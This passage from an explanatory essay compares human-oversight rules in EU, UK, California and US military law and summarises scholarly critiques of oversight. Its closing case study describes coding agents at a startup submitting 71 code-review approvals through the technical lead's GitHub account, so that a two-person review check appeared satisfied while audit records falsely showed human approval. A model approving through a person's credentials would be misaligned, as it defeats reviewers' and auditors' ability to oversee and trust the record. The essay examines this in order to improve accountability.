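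None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because a separate amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. Negotiators reached agreement in May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Parliament approved the measures in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators or courts will judge whether oversight is effective.

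### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Most solely automated decisions are now allowed if the organization tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. California's privacy regulator also allows automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Businesses already making these decisions have until January 1, 2027, to start giving people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

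Both laws depend on a definition of human involvement.

| Law | Definition |
|---|---|
| UK | A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" |
| California | The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", analyze that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision |

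The UK definition doesn't explain what "meaningful" means. It requires organizations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, and ministers can later specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful. California's wording is more useful for designing a review screen. A loan officer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails its test if the applicant's file contains anything else that matters. So the test requires the reviewer to have something to check the output against, like the original invoice in the earlier example.

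However, an officer who reads the whole file and then always agrees with the model could pass California's test. Neither definition requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

The definitions also make the applicant give up some rights in exchange for human review. In California, a business with a qualifying reviewer isn't using automated decision-making technology, so it doesn't have to offer the notice or the opt-out. Article 22 has a similar effect, because its right to contest a decision applies only to solely automated decisions. The applicant has less need of these rights if the reviewer is good, but gets little in return for losing them if the reviewer only looks good on paper.

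### Human judgment in war

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might meet the standard by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. Many such weapons need a senior review before development and again before use. The directive covers weapon systems, so it arguably does not cover software that recommends targets to staff, as Maven reportedly did before the strike in Minab.

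In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to setting limits a month earlier, so the statements commit neither country to a particular role for people.

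### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look safe?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited decisions made by software alone, some required that staff be free to overrule it, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green first objects that people can't provide the oversight these policies assume. They follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse.

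Green's second objection is that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. The promise of oversight makes the system seem acceptable, so nobody has to settle whether the agency should be using it. Green would reverse the burden of proof, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

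In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that after an accident, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Many accounts nevertheless blamed operator error.

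The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although its software and staffing had contributed to the crash, and the operator later pleaded guilty. But she had been watching a video instead of the road. Elish's idea explains why the blame fell unevenly, but it does not show that the operator was blameless.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that people do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can also explain a decision, treat an applicant with dignity, slow down a process that is moving too fast, or take responsibility for the result. They want legislators to specify which of these jobs the person has, because someone well placed to do one may be badly placed to do another. A loan applicant might reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that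 person were no more accurate than the model.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence that reviewers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. He would design oversight assuming that overseers may fail, for example by limiting their terms and having several people decide together. Article 14 also partly addresses both objections. It requires suitable tools and staff rather than just any human, and its duties fall on developers and employers, so a regulator could pursue a company rather than the loan officer.

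Green's first objection is too strong as a general claim, because the Swedish breast screening trial shows that people and a model can work well together when the reviewers are skilled and have an image to check. But his proposal to demand evidence first is sound. It would allow that screening program and stop a system whose reviewers miss most mistakes. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Technical standards could require that measurement before the duties take effect.

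### Proving that a person decided

All these rules depend on an organization being able to tell afterwards whether a person made a decision. The GDPR also requires the organization to be able to demonstrate its compliance. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how hard it became to tell whether a person had made a decision at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The case concerns changes to program code, not decisions about individuals, so Article 22 doesn't apply, but a lender could have the same problem.

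The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its product. Its code was on GitHub, which blocked any change to the main version until an account other than the author's had approved it. From October 3 to October 16, 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version, not counting routine updates by a bot. All 263 had a valid approval, but for 71 (27%) the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the account of the technical lead, Adam Manji. The agents had no accounts of their own, so GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

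Manji had made some of the decisions in those 71 cases himself and had an agent pass them on. He had left others to agents he had instructed to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which, so he compared GitHub's data with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions to see what he could still establish.

| Question about an approval | GitHub's record | Agents' transcripts |
|---|---|---|
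| Which account gave it, and when? | Yes | Not needed |
| Did an agent submit it? | No | Yes |
| Did a person read the change? | No | No |
| Who decided to accept the change? | No | No |

Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write the code. In those cases, an auditor would have seen one colleague checking another's work, even though an agent had submitted the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the product that customers use.

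The other 192 changes had approvals from engineers' accounts, but this doesn't prove that people reviewed them unaided. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to post them. The same engineer once approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a related problem. GitHub recorded the approvals without the condition, and both changes were merged without the fix.

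The AI Act's rule for biometric identification could have the same problem. The system's logs must identify the people who verified a match, but if software can act through their accounts, two names in a log don't show that two people looked at the face.

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only approvals made with credentials that no agent can use. An agent's note that "the lead approved this" would not be independent evidence. He had not yet made these changes when he wrote the paper, and no auditor had assessed the records. The study covers one company with a three-person engineering team, and Manji directed the agents and manages the two engineers he surveyed.

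Manji also advises teams to state what an approval means, because separate identities would show who approved but not what that person had checked. For the engineer who worked with review agents, approval meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not having read every line.
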